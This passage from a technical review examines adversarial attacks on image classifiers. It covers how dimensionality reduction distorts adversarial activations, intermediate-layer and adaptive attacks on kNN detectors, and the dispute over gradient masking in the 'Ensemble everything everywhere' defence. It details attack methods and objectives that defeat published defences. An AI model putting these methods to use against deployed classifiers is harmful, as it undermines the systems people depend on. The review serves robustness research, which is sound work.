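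The usual rule of keeping 90% or 95% of the variance doesn't solve this. In the second half of the network, the components needed for 90% of the accuracy contained only 20% to 40% of the variance. The rule also gives different numbers of components in different networks. Bečková's research group found that the number needed for 95% of a class's variance fell steadily through a network for handwritten digits, but first rose in one for house numbers. As with the class distances, they left out their CIFAR-10 networks because the layer sizes varied.

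Harley and colleagues used only clean images, so they don't show how many components it takes to place an adversarial example correctly. Other evidence suggests that good results on clean images may not carry over to adversarial ones.

### What two-dimensional maps hide

Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, compared several dimensionality reduction methods on the same adversarial activations. They trained an 18-layer residual network to 92.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and attacked the 9,276 test images it classified correctly. FGSM and BIM had a perturbation budget of 3/255, and the Carlini-Wagner attack minimised the L2 norm of the perturbation. They then reduced the 512 activations in the last hidden layer to two dimensions. Their score is the share of adversarial examples whose nearest clean image on the two-dimensional map belongs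 to the class the network predicts. The table gives averages over 100 random seeds.

| Reduction to two dimensions | Fitted on | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UMAP | Clean and adversarial | 86.2% | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| t-SNE | Clean and adversarial | 85.5% | 99.5% | 21.4% |
| PCA | Clean and adversarial | 29.0% | 40.6% | 19.7% |
| UMAP with a trained neural network | Clean only | 81.9% | 97.7% | 26.3% |
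| PCA | Clean only | 28.9% | 37.7% | 20.6% |
| UMAP | Clean only | 15.9% | 13.8% | 12.0% |

UMAP places 99.5% of the BIM examples next to the predicted class when the adversarial activations are included in drawing the map, but only 13.8%, close to chance for ten classes, when they are added afterward. The drop probably comes from how UMAP adds new points to an existing map, because a neural network trained to imitate UMAP on clean images alone placed 97.7% of them next to the predicted class. Dale and colleagues saw a related problem when they placed activations from one network on a UMAP map drawn from another. Every activation got a position, but the points bunched tightly together when the networks' features had little in common.

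The random seed mattered much less, changing the score by about half a percentage point for UMAP fitted on everything. Steinberg and Munro left all other settings at their defaults, so this doesn't show that UMAP is insensitive to the number of neighbours in its graph or to how closely it may pack points. Using fewer neighbours emphasises local detail and can split a class into separate clusters, while using more emphasises the overall arrangement. Bečková writes that t-SNE's result depends heavily on its parameters, which is why her group added measurements that don't involve random optimisation.

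PCA's low scores are partly due to geometry. If ten classes have fully collapsed into a simplex, their averages are spread equally over nine directions, so two components can keep only two ninths of the variation between classes. Even so, Harley and colleagues needed only two or three components to classify most clean images in the late blocks, while Steinberg and Munro's two components placed 41% of the BIM examples near the predicted class. This is only a hint that a reduction can work for clean images and fail for adversarial ones, because the two networks may have collapsed to different degrees.

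The Carlini-Wagner column is the hardest to interpret. Steinberg and Munro designed the score on the assumption that an adversarial example should be next to the predicted class in the last hidden layer, which is false if the narrow version of the late-error view is right. A low score could mean that the map distorts the activations, or that the activations are still closer to the correct class. On one of the maps, attacked aeroplanes lay just outside the aeroplane cluster, as one would expect from an attack that stops just past the boundary. A score for the original 512 numbers would show which explanation is right, but the comparison includes only scores for the reduced data. Steinberg and Munro suspect that the score may not suit this attack.

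Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k∗ Distribution*, work in the original space instead of on a map. For each image, they sort all the other images by distance and find the first one from a different class. Its rank is the image's k∗ value. In the two-neuron example above, the adversarial example's k∗ relative to the correct class is 2 in the full space and 1 on the first principal component, so k∗ detects the change that the neighbour ratio with k = 3 misses.

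The distribution of k∗ over a class shows how the class is arranged. If most images have low values, the class is fractured into small clusters with other classes in between. If most values are high, it forms a single cluster, and a roughly even spread indicates overlap with another class. Kotyan and colleagues compared these distributions for a ResNet-50, using 1,280 images in 16 classes, with maps from t-SNE, UMAP, PCA and Isomap. The distributions made it easier to compare how the network arranged different classes. Fracturing matters for locating errors because an adversarial example may be near one fragment of its correct class and far from the rest. However, k∗ counts ranks, so like the neighbour ratio it ignores how far away the neighbours are.

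#### From UMAP maps to a loss

Pócoš and colleagues began their study of entanglement by mapping the test images, adversarial examples and rubbish examples with UMAP. On most layers of all three networks, the four kinds of adversarial example lay close to the test images. They separated visibly only towards the last layers, where the PGD examples were furthest from the test images.

They then used the soft nearest-neighbour loss to check whether this also held in the original dimensions, and it did in the two MNIST networks. Adversarial examples were mixed in with the test images, and PGD examples separated earlier than the others. The separation was gradual in the fully connected network but occurred only in the last few layers of the convolutional one.

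The loss was probably too unstable to use on the CIFAR-10 network because it contains terms of the form exp(−squared distance / T). In single-precision arithmetic, exp(−104) rounds to zero. If squared distances are around 20,000 and T is below about 190, every term rounds to zero and the loss becomes zero divided by zero. Subtracting each point's smallest squared distance before taking exponentials, and starting T near the average squared distance, usually prevents this. Without such a fix, the UMAP maps are the only support for the claim that adversarial examples are mixed in with test images in the CIFAR-10 network, the largest of the three.

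### Whether reduction keeps the adversarial displacement

If dimensionality reduction discards the adversarial displacement, an attacked image will look clean. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that the directions in which a network is easiest to attack are the same ones it uses to classify, which is one reason to expect the reduction to keep the displacement.

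One group of researchers looked for the directions in pixel space along which the boundaries between classes curve most sharply. Moving almost any image along such a direction changed its class score in a predictable way. In one CIFAR-10 network, for example, adding a faint diamond-striped pattern to a picture of a deer turned it into a "frog". They then kept only the images' components along the most curved directions. A small number of these directions was often enough for the network to classify the images about as well as before, while the flattest directions contributed very little. The perturbations from several attacks were concentrated in the same small set of directions.

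If the same is true of activations, a reduction that keeps everything the network uses to classify should also keep most of the displacement. But PCA and pooling don't select directions by their usefulness for classification. Another experiment by Jetley and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They shrank 227-pixel-wide ImageNet pictures and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail, and did the same to perturbations from DeepFool, a minimal-norm attack on the original network. The shares of length in the table are calculated from their average norms.

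| Reduced width | Length of image kept | Length of perturbation kept | Accuracy on clean images | Predictions changed by the attack | Predictions changed by a perturbation ten times as large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 227 (no reduction) | 100% | 100% | 57.75% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 83% | 55.80% | 32.75% | 97.65% |
| 100 | 97% | 59% | 48.10% | 41.65% | 88.30% |

Reduction to 100 pixels kept 97% of the average image's length but only 59% of the perturbation's, and more than half the predictions survived an attack that had previously changed all of them. Anyone testing for errors after such a reduction would conclude that the attack had failed on most images. But the network with the resizing step was still vulnerable. A perturbation ten times as large, still only a few percent of the image's length, changed most predictions again. Jetley and colleagues also found that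 an attack designed for the resized network needed only a small perturbation.

An early test of PCA as a defence supports the same conclusion. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that reducing handwritten digits to their first principal components made a fully connected network harder to attack. However, even with only 25 components, the network was less robust than almost any undefended convolutional network.

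These experiments reduce pixels, and a displacement in a hidden layer may behave differently. One can measure this directly. If P is the projection onto the components that a reduction keeps, and d is the displacement of the activation, the share of the displacement that survives is

‖P·d‖² / ‖d‖²

Two reference values help to interpret the share of an adversarial displacement's squared length that remains after projection onto the principal components. A displacement in a random direction would keep, on average, a share equal to the number of components divided by the number of neurons, which is 0.4% for 256 components and 65,536 neurons. The difference between two ordinary images would keep, on average, the share of variance that the components explain. If an adversarial displacement keeps much less than ordinary differences do, the reduced space will make the attack look weaker than it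 is.

Detectors of adversarial images provide indirect evidence that attacks change the principal components in unusual ways. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) describes a detector by Li and Li that applies PCA to the outputs of convolutional layers and passes the results to a series of classifiers. In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019), a classifier detected 93.36% of adversarial images from their contributions to an image's principal components. Both detectors would work even if the unusual part of the displacement were unrelated to class, so they don't show that PCA preserves which class an activation is closest to.

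### Checks on a neighbour result

Nobody seems to have published a layer-by-layer neighbour test on adversarial examples in a deep residual network with and without dimensionality reduction. Harley and colleagues compared reduced and full activations at every block, but only for clean images. Steinberg and Munro used adversarial examples, but only at one layer and in two dimensions. Dubey and colleagues tested four layers, always after pooling and PCA. The full comparison would take little compute for a CIFAR-10 network. Comparing 10,000 attacked images with 50,000 training images at the largest layer in Gafvert and colleagues' network takes about 33 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes.

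Analyses should vary the number of neighbours, k, because the studies use very different values. Steinberg and Munro's score depends on a single neighbour, while Harley and colleagues used 10, Dubey and colleagues 50, and Papernot and McDaniel 75. If an activation's 8 nearest images belong to the correct class and the next 40 to the predicted class, the neighbour ratio is 1 for k = 8, 0.4 for k = 20 and 0.17 for k = 48. All three ratios are accurate, and they differ because the activation is in a small pocket of its own class. A claim that an activation "stays with the correct class" should hold over a wide range of k.

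The distance measure should vary too. Suppose an adversarial example has activation (3, 1), the nearest cat has (10, 2) and the nearest dog has (2, 2). The dog is closer by Euclidean distance (1.4, against 7.1 for the cat), but the cat is closer by cosine similarity (0.99, against 0.89 for the dog). Cosine similarity doesn't depend on an activation's length, and the predicted class depends on it little, since doubling the last hidden activation doubles every class score except for the added constants. Euclidean distance does change when an attack makes an activation unusually short or long. If the two measures disagree, the attack may have changed mainly the strength of the response and not its pattern. Cosine similarity also depends on where zero is, so it can change if one subtracts the average activation first.

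Published tests often change several of these settings at once, so it is impossible to tell which one matters. For example, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) compares two neighbour-based defences on handwritten digits. One uses cosine distance on each layer with k = 75, and the other uses pooled activations reduced to 64 dimensions with PCA.

A comparison of full and reduced activations should include at least one PCA fitted only to clean training images and one random projection of the same size. If the correct class has the most neighbours in the PCA space but not in the full or randomly projected space, the PCA has probably discarded the adversarial displacement. Agreement between the PCA and the random projection is weaker evidence than agreement with the full activations. t-SNE and UMAP maps are useful for noticing patterns to check in the original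 space.

Each combination of settings needs its own baseline from clean images, because changing the settings changes their neighbours too. Suppose that in an early block the neighbour ratio for attacked images is 0.60 with full activations and 0.75 with 100 components, while the ratio for the unattacked originals is 0.65 and 0.90, respectively. The attack then lowered the ratio by 0.05 in the full space and by 0.15 in the reduced one, so the reduction made the effect of the attack easier to see. Without the clean baselines, the rise from 0.60 to 0.75 could be misread as a sign that the reduction moved the attacked images closer to their correct class.

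## Whether middle layers stay correct when attacked directly

A middle layer can also seem correct because no attack has targeted it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan directly attacked readouts from an ordinary ResNet-152, and all of them failed, so no single layer was robust. An attack on one part of the network had little effect on the others, so their experiment does not show whether one perturbation can fool the output and the middle layers together.

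A rough calculation suggests that one perturbation can fool the readouts at many layers at once, but only with a larger budget. Suppose an attacker adds up the margins of K readouts and changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the sum. If the readouts' gradients are unrelated, equally large and normally distributed, each margin falls by 1/√K of what an attack on that readout alone would achieve. For 54 readouts this is about a seventh, which is still six times the typical effect of random noise of the same size on a CIFAR-10 image. If the readouts instead form three groups (early, middle and late), with nearly the same gradients within each group and unrelated gradients across groups, each margin falls by 58% of what a separate attack would achieve, and a budget 1.7 times as large makes up for the loss.

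### Attacks that use hidden layers

Some attacks use hidden layers to fool networks that the attacker can't inspect. Adversarial examples computed on one network often fool other networks too, which researchers call transfer, but less reliably, because they exploit details of the first network. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to make an existing adversarial example transfer better.

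They start from the observation that longer perturbations usually do more damage but are also easier to see. This trade-off applies to pixels and not to hidden layers, where an activation can move much further while the image stays within the same pixel budget. Let x be the original image, x′ the existing adversarial example, and h(x) the activation at a chosen layer. The attack searches within the budget for a new image x″ that maximises

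(h(x″) − h(x)) · (h(x′) − h(x))

If the existing displacement is (3, 0), keeping it gives a value of 9. A displacement of (5, 4) gives 15, so the attack selects it even though (5, 4) points partly in a different direction. A second version of the attack explicitly weighs length against direction. It transferred better but needed separate tuning for each network.

Huang and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy. The table shows the networks' accuracy on adversarial examples computed on the ResNet-18, before and after the attack refined them at layer 4 (layers are numbered 0 to 6). The momentum attack is an iterative version of FGSM.

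| Network | Momentum attack | Refined at layer 4 | Carlini-Wagner | Refined at layer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 (source) | 5.7% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| SENet-18 | 33.8% | 30.6% | 85.4% | 41.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 35.1% | 30.4% | 84.4% | 41.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.1% | 37.7% | 90.6% | 57.3% |

Carlini-Wagner examples hardly transferred at first, probably because they stop just past the source network's decision boundary. Enlarging their displacement in a middle layer lowered the other networks' accuracy by 33 to 44 percentage points. Layers 5 and 6 worked better than layer 4 for fooling the ResNet-18 itself, which fits the idea that networks have more in common in their middle layers than near the output. Huang and colleagues can choose the layer without access to the other networks. At every layer, they divide the length of the new displacement by that of the old one,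 and they pick the last layer at which this ratio peaks.

The first row of the table seems to contradict Fort and Lakshminarayanan, who found that attacks on middle layers left the late readouts mostly correct. In the ResNet-18, enlarging a displacement at layer 4 clearly affected the output. The results probably differ because the two attacks push in different directions. Huang and colleagues start from an attack on the output, so they enlarge a displacement that the later layers already respond to. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's attack follows the weights of a readout, a direction that the later layers may not respond to. Whether a middle-layer attack reaches the output therefore depends on how the attacker defines success at the middle layer.

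In *LAFEAT* (2021), Yunrui Yu, Xitong Gao and Cheng-Zhong Xu attacked the hidden layers of seven published defences that had reported high accuracy under PGD. They trained a readout on one residual block at a time and ran 100 steps of PGD against that readout instead of the network's output. Many of the resulting images also fooled the complete network, even when the attack targeted an early block, and some defences failed badly. The full LAFEAT attack combines readouts from several layers with momentum, a step size that shrinks over time and a different loss function. When the paper appeared, this attack matched the best result on the public CIFAR-10 leaderboard for attacks on TRADES, a form of adversarial training.

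These defences may have protected the output but not the hidden layers. Alternatively, the output may have given PGD poor gradients, while the readouts gave it better ones for finding errors that already existed. Yu and colleagues point out that the usual loss saturates easily, which can leave an attack without a useful gradient. In both cases, accuracy under an attack on the output overstated the networks' robustness.

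### A defence that combines layers and resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan turned the disagreement between layers into a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It has three parts:

1. The network receives four copies of each image at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarged again to a common size. Each copy gets its own random noise, a small shift of up to three pixels, and slight changes in contrast and colour. The first layer therefore has 12 input channels instead of 3.
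2. A linear readout at each layer classifies the image.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the readouts' scores into one prediction.

Averaging the readouts would let an attacker succeed by fooling one of them very strongly. CrossMax first subtracts each readout's highest score from all its scores, so its top class gets 0 and the others are negative. Then it takes each class's highest value across the readouts and subtracts it from that class's values. Finally, it predicts the class with the largest third-highest value across the readouts.

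Here is an example with five readouts and two classes, in which an attack has fooled only the fifth readout:

| Readout | Cat score | Dog score | Cat after first step | Dog after first step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 |

The average score is 4.2 for "cat" and 9.2 for "dog", so averaging gives the wrong answer. The second step changes nothing here because both classes already have a maximum of 0. The third-highest values are 0 for "cat" and −3 for "dog", so CrossMax predicts "cat". To change that prediction, the attacker would have to fool at least three of the five readouts.

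Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a ResNet-152 with this design, without adversarial training, and tested it with a version of AutoAttack for networks that use randomness. At a budget of 8/255, they reported accuracy under attack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.7% and 42.7% for the best adversarially trained networks on the public leaderboard. Adding light adversarial training raised their network's accuracy to about 78% and 51%.

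The readouts account for only part of this. On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution input alone gave 41%, adding the readouts gave 53%, and combining three such networks gave 72%. On CIFAR-100, the same steps gave 25%, 46% and 48%. The CIFAR-10 figures again come from only 128 images, so they are rough.

They also tried CrossMax on the readouts of a ResNet-152 without the multi-resolution input, which is closer to the networks in the dispute about layers. The output layer alone and the average of the readouts both lost their accuracy at a budget of around 3/255, while CrossMax still had some accuracy at 5/255. The ratio between these budgets is close to the factor of 1.7 calculated above for three independent groups of layers. That may be a coincidence, particularly since CrossMax also makes attacks harder to compute.

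### Gradient masking and the reply

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which should point towards a nearby adversarial example. A defence masks its gradients when they don't point there. The attack then fails and the network seems robust, even though adversarial examples exist. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 100 is enough to cause this. The predictions and class boundaries stay the same, but a lead of 2 for the correct class becomes 200. The wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. The loss and its gradient are also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

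*REGroup* (2020) distinguishes three ways a defence can disrupt gradient-based attacks: making gradients very small, removing them, or adding noise to them. One way to check for this is to run attacks that don't use gradients. Another is to give the attacker an unlimited budget, which should reduce accuracy to 0%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on voting, a ResNet-20 kept 16% accuracy against one attack that could change every pixel by any amount, a sign that the attack was failing.

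"Ensemble everything everywhere" had features that made gradient masking likely. Its random noise changes the gradient at every evaluation. CrossMax uses one value for each class, so most of the gradient passes through a few readouts, and these can differ from step to step. But when Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimised images against the defence, the changes looked like the target class to people. This often happens with robust networks, and it suggested that the gradients were useful.

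Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, argued that the defence was not robust. They plotted the loss around an image and found a spiky surface that became much smoother when they switched off the randomness. To test the original evaluation, they replaced the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

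In the first version of their paper, Zhang's team reported that stronger attacks reduced accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. These figures are wrong because the perturbations exceeded the budget of 8/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the mistake to the final stage of the attack, which ran up to 20 rounds of PGD. Each round stayed within 8/255 of the previous round's result instead of the original image, so the total perturbation grew to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255. Zhang's team acknowledged the mistake.

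The corrected and retitled paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, has these results for 100 test images, averaged over ten runs:

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the readouts | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
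| Same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and one based on Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The fourth row shows the masking most clearly. The attackers replaced CrossMax with a simple average, computed perturbations against that copy, and tested the perturbed images on the real defence. These perturbations worked much better than those computed against the real defence. They should have worked less well if CrossMax had made the network robust, so it had mainly been hiding the direction in which to perturb the images.

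Fort accepts that the defence is vulnerable but disputes how vulnerable it is. His attack, which stayed within the budget, left a stronger network that used all 54 layers with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He calls this figure preliminary. The two teams attacked different networks, so the gap between 13.6% and 20% could come from the difference between the networks or from Fort's attack being weaker. Both figures are less than half of the original 48%.

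He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed an audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the network's labels, which called a house a road and the sea a mountain. If a perturbation changes what a picture shows, a change of class in a middle layer is not an error. But two selected images and a short list of answers are weak evidence that this happens often. Some of the perturbations in the corrected paper were also interpretable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others were not.

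The attacks refute the claim that combining layers this way gives high robustness at 8/255, but not the observation that started the dispute, that middle readouts of an ordinary network stay mostly correct under an attack on its output. The attackers didn't test ordinary networks. An ordinary network is probably easier to fool, because the multi-resolution input provided much of the defence's measured robustness. The paper also doesn't report how many readouts each successful image fooled, so some middle layers may have been correct even when the ensemble was wrong.

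Jabary's master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (2025), tested Fort and Lakshminarayanan's approach with the official code. He combined linear readouts from the layers of a ResNet and added noise during training. He considers the approach promising but concludes that robustness is not attainable without adversarial training. Because he used the original implementation, his results apply to that design and not to every way of combining layers.

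### Detectors that compare layers

Papernot and McDaniel tested Deep k-Nearest Neighbors with an adaptive attack that imitated another image's first-layer activation. They assumed that images with similar first layers would also have similar later ones, but the attack mostly failed on digits. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, considered it unnecessary to match one particular image, since an attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class.

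Neighbour counts are hard to attack with gradients because a small change to an image usually leaves all its neighbours the same. The count stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the jump with a smooth curve. They chose m training images x₁ … x_m from a wrong class and minimised

Σ over layers l, Σ over images i of σ(‖h_l(xᵢ) − h_l(x + δ)‖ − η_l)

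Here h_l is the activation at layer l, and η_l is the typical distance to the 75th neighbour at that layer. σ is a steep S-shaped function that is close to 0 for images much nearer than η_l and close to 1 for images much farther away. An image slightly farther away than η_l therefore still produces a gradient that pulls the adversarial example towards it. The attacker must know the training set and the network's weights.

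They rebuilt the method for handwritten digits with the same architecture and 75 neighbours. The table compares their attack with the one that imitates the first layer. Credibility is averaged over test images in the first row and over successful adversarial examples in the other rows.

| Attack | Accuracy | Average credibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% | 0.66 |
| Imitate first layer, L∞ up to 0.2 | 88.9% | 0.08 |
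| Attack neighbours at all layers, L∞ up to 0.2 | 17.4% | 0.10 |
| Imitate first layer, L2 about 3.4 | 50.0% | 0.14 |
| Attack neighbours at all layers, L2 about 3.4 | 0.6% | 0.38 |

At an L∞ budget of 0.3, where the older attack had mostly failed, accuracy fell to zero. Another version of the attack, which also tried to keep the L2 size small, fooled the method on every digit with an average L2 size of 2.16. Some changes were visible, and in one the top of a 4 closed until it looked like a 9.

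This attack is one of the few that target several layers together. Sitawarin and Wagner show the neighbours of one attacked digit, a 6 that the method classified as a 5. Most neighbours in the first layer were still 6s, but the middle layers were already wrong, with mostly 5s, and almost all the neighbours in the last layer were 5s. The network has only four layers, and digits are much simpler than photographs, so the result may not apply to a deep residual network.

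Many of the adversarial digits still had low credibility. A detector that rejects images with credibility below 0.1 misses 28% of the successful examples at a budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. It also rejects enough ordinary digits to reduce accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 91.15%. Sitawarin and Wagner didn't design their attack to produce high credibility, so these detection rates are probably too optimistic.

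*Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, a follow-up by the same researchers, improved the attack. The new version updates the chosen training images and the distance threshold as the adversarial example moves, and tries starting points from other classes to avoid getting stuck near the original. The paper compared several neighbour-based defences on digits by the average L2 perturbation needed to fool them, using 100 images for each. It used the Carlini-Wagner attack on the two networks without a neighbour search.

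| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Average L2 perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.40 |
| Neighbours at all four layers | 98.8% | 1.75 |
| Neighbours at the last convolutional layer | 99.1% | 1.52 |
| Neighbours after pooling and PCA | 98.4% | 1.26 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.5% | 2.83 |
| Adversarially trained network, neighbours at all four layers | 97.7% | 2.46 |

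Comparing all four layers forced the attacker to use a perturbation about 25% larger than the ordinary network required, whereas adversarial training doubled the required perturbation. Adding a neighbour search to the adversarially trained network made it easier to fool. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* also adapts a method with pooling and PCA from Dubey and colleagues, which did worse on digits than no defence. Dubey and colleagues designed their method for ImageNet, where it may perform differently.

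Credibility was harder to manipulate than the predicted class. To raise it to at least 0.275, the attack needed an average perturbation of 3.39, almost twice the 1.75 needed to change the prediction. To reach the maximum credibility of 1, it needed 4.03. Changes of this size were clearly visible and contained features of the wrong digit. Fooling the layers just enough to change the prediction therefore takes a much smaller perturbation than making an image look typical of the wrong class at every layer, at least for digits and L2 perturbations. Sitawarin and Wagner caution that a better attack might change this.

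The newest of these detectors is the one in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025), which compares an image with the average activations of each class. For class c, it computes

S_c = Σ over layers l of w_l · cos(h_l(x), μ_l,c)

where μ_l,c is the average activation of class c at layer l and w_l is the layer's weight. The detector leaves out the last layers, where the activations are tightly clustered, and treats an image as adversarial if its highest S_c is below a threshold. The network classifies the remaining images as usual, while images that the detector flags get their class from three middle layers.

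Nuolin Sun and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of Auto-PGD at 8/255 and report detection rates of 80.28% for a ResNet-20 and 82.8% for a ResNet-18. With the method, the ResNet-18 had 46.1% accuracy under attack and 80.01% on clean images, compared with 4.9% and 92.24% without it. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 50.74% accuracy under attack and 78.48% on clean images. Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks are more robust than people assume.

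That comparison is unfair to adversarial training. The attack on the adversarially trained network presumably used that network's own gradients, while the attack on the new method targeted only the network's output and ignored the detector. Sun and colleagues report no adaptive attack. They also used attacked images to set the threshold and to choose the middle layers by accuracy. Those images apparently came from the same test set, which would favor the method further.

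An adaptive attack looks easier here than against Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, because cosine similarity changes smoothly with the activation. An attacker could add S_c for the wrong class to the PGD objective and push the image above the threshold without approximating a neighbour count. The perturbation would still have to fit within 8/255, and the middle layers would have to move towards the wrong class along with the output. Until someone runs such an attack, the 46.1% is evidence only that these layers often keep the correct class when the attacker doesn't target them.
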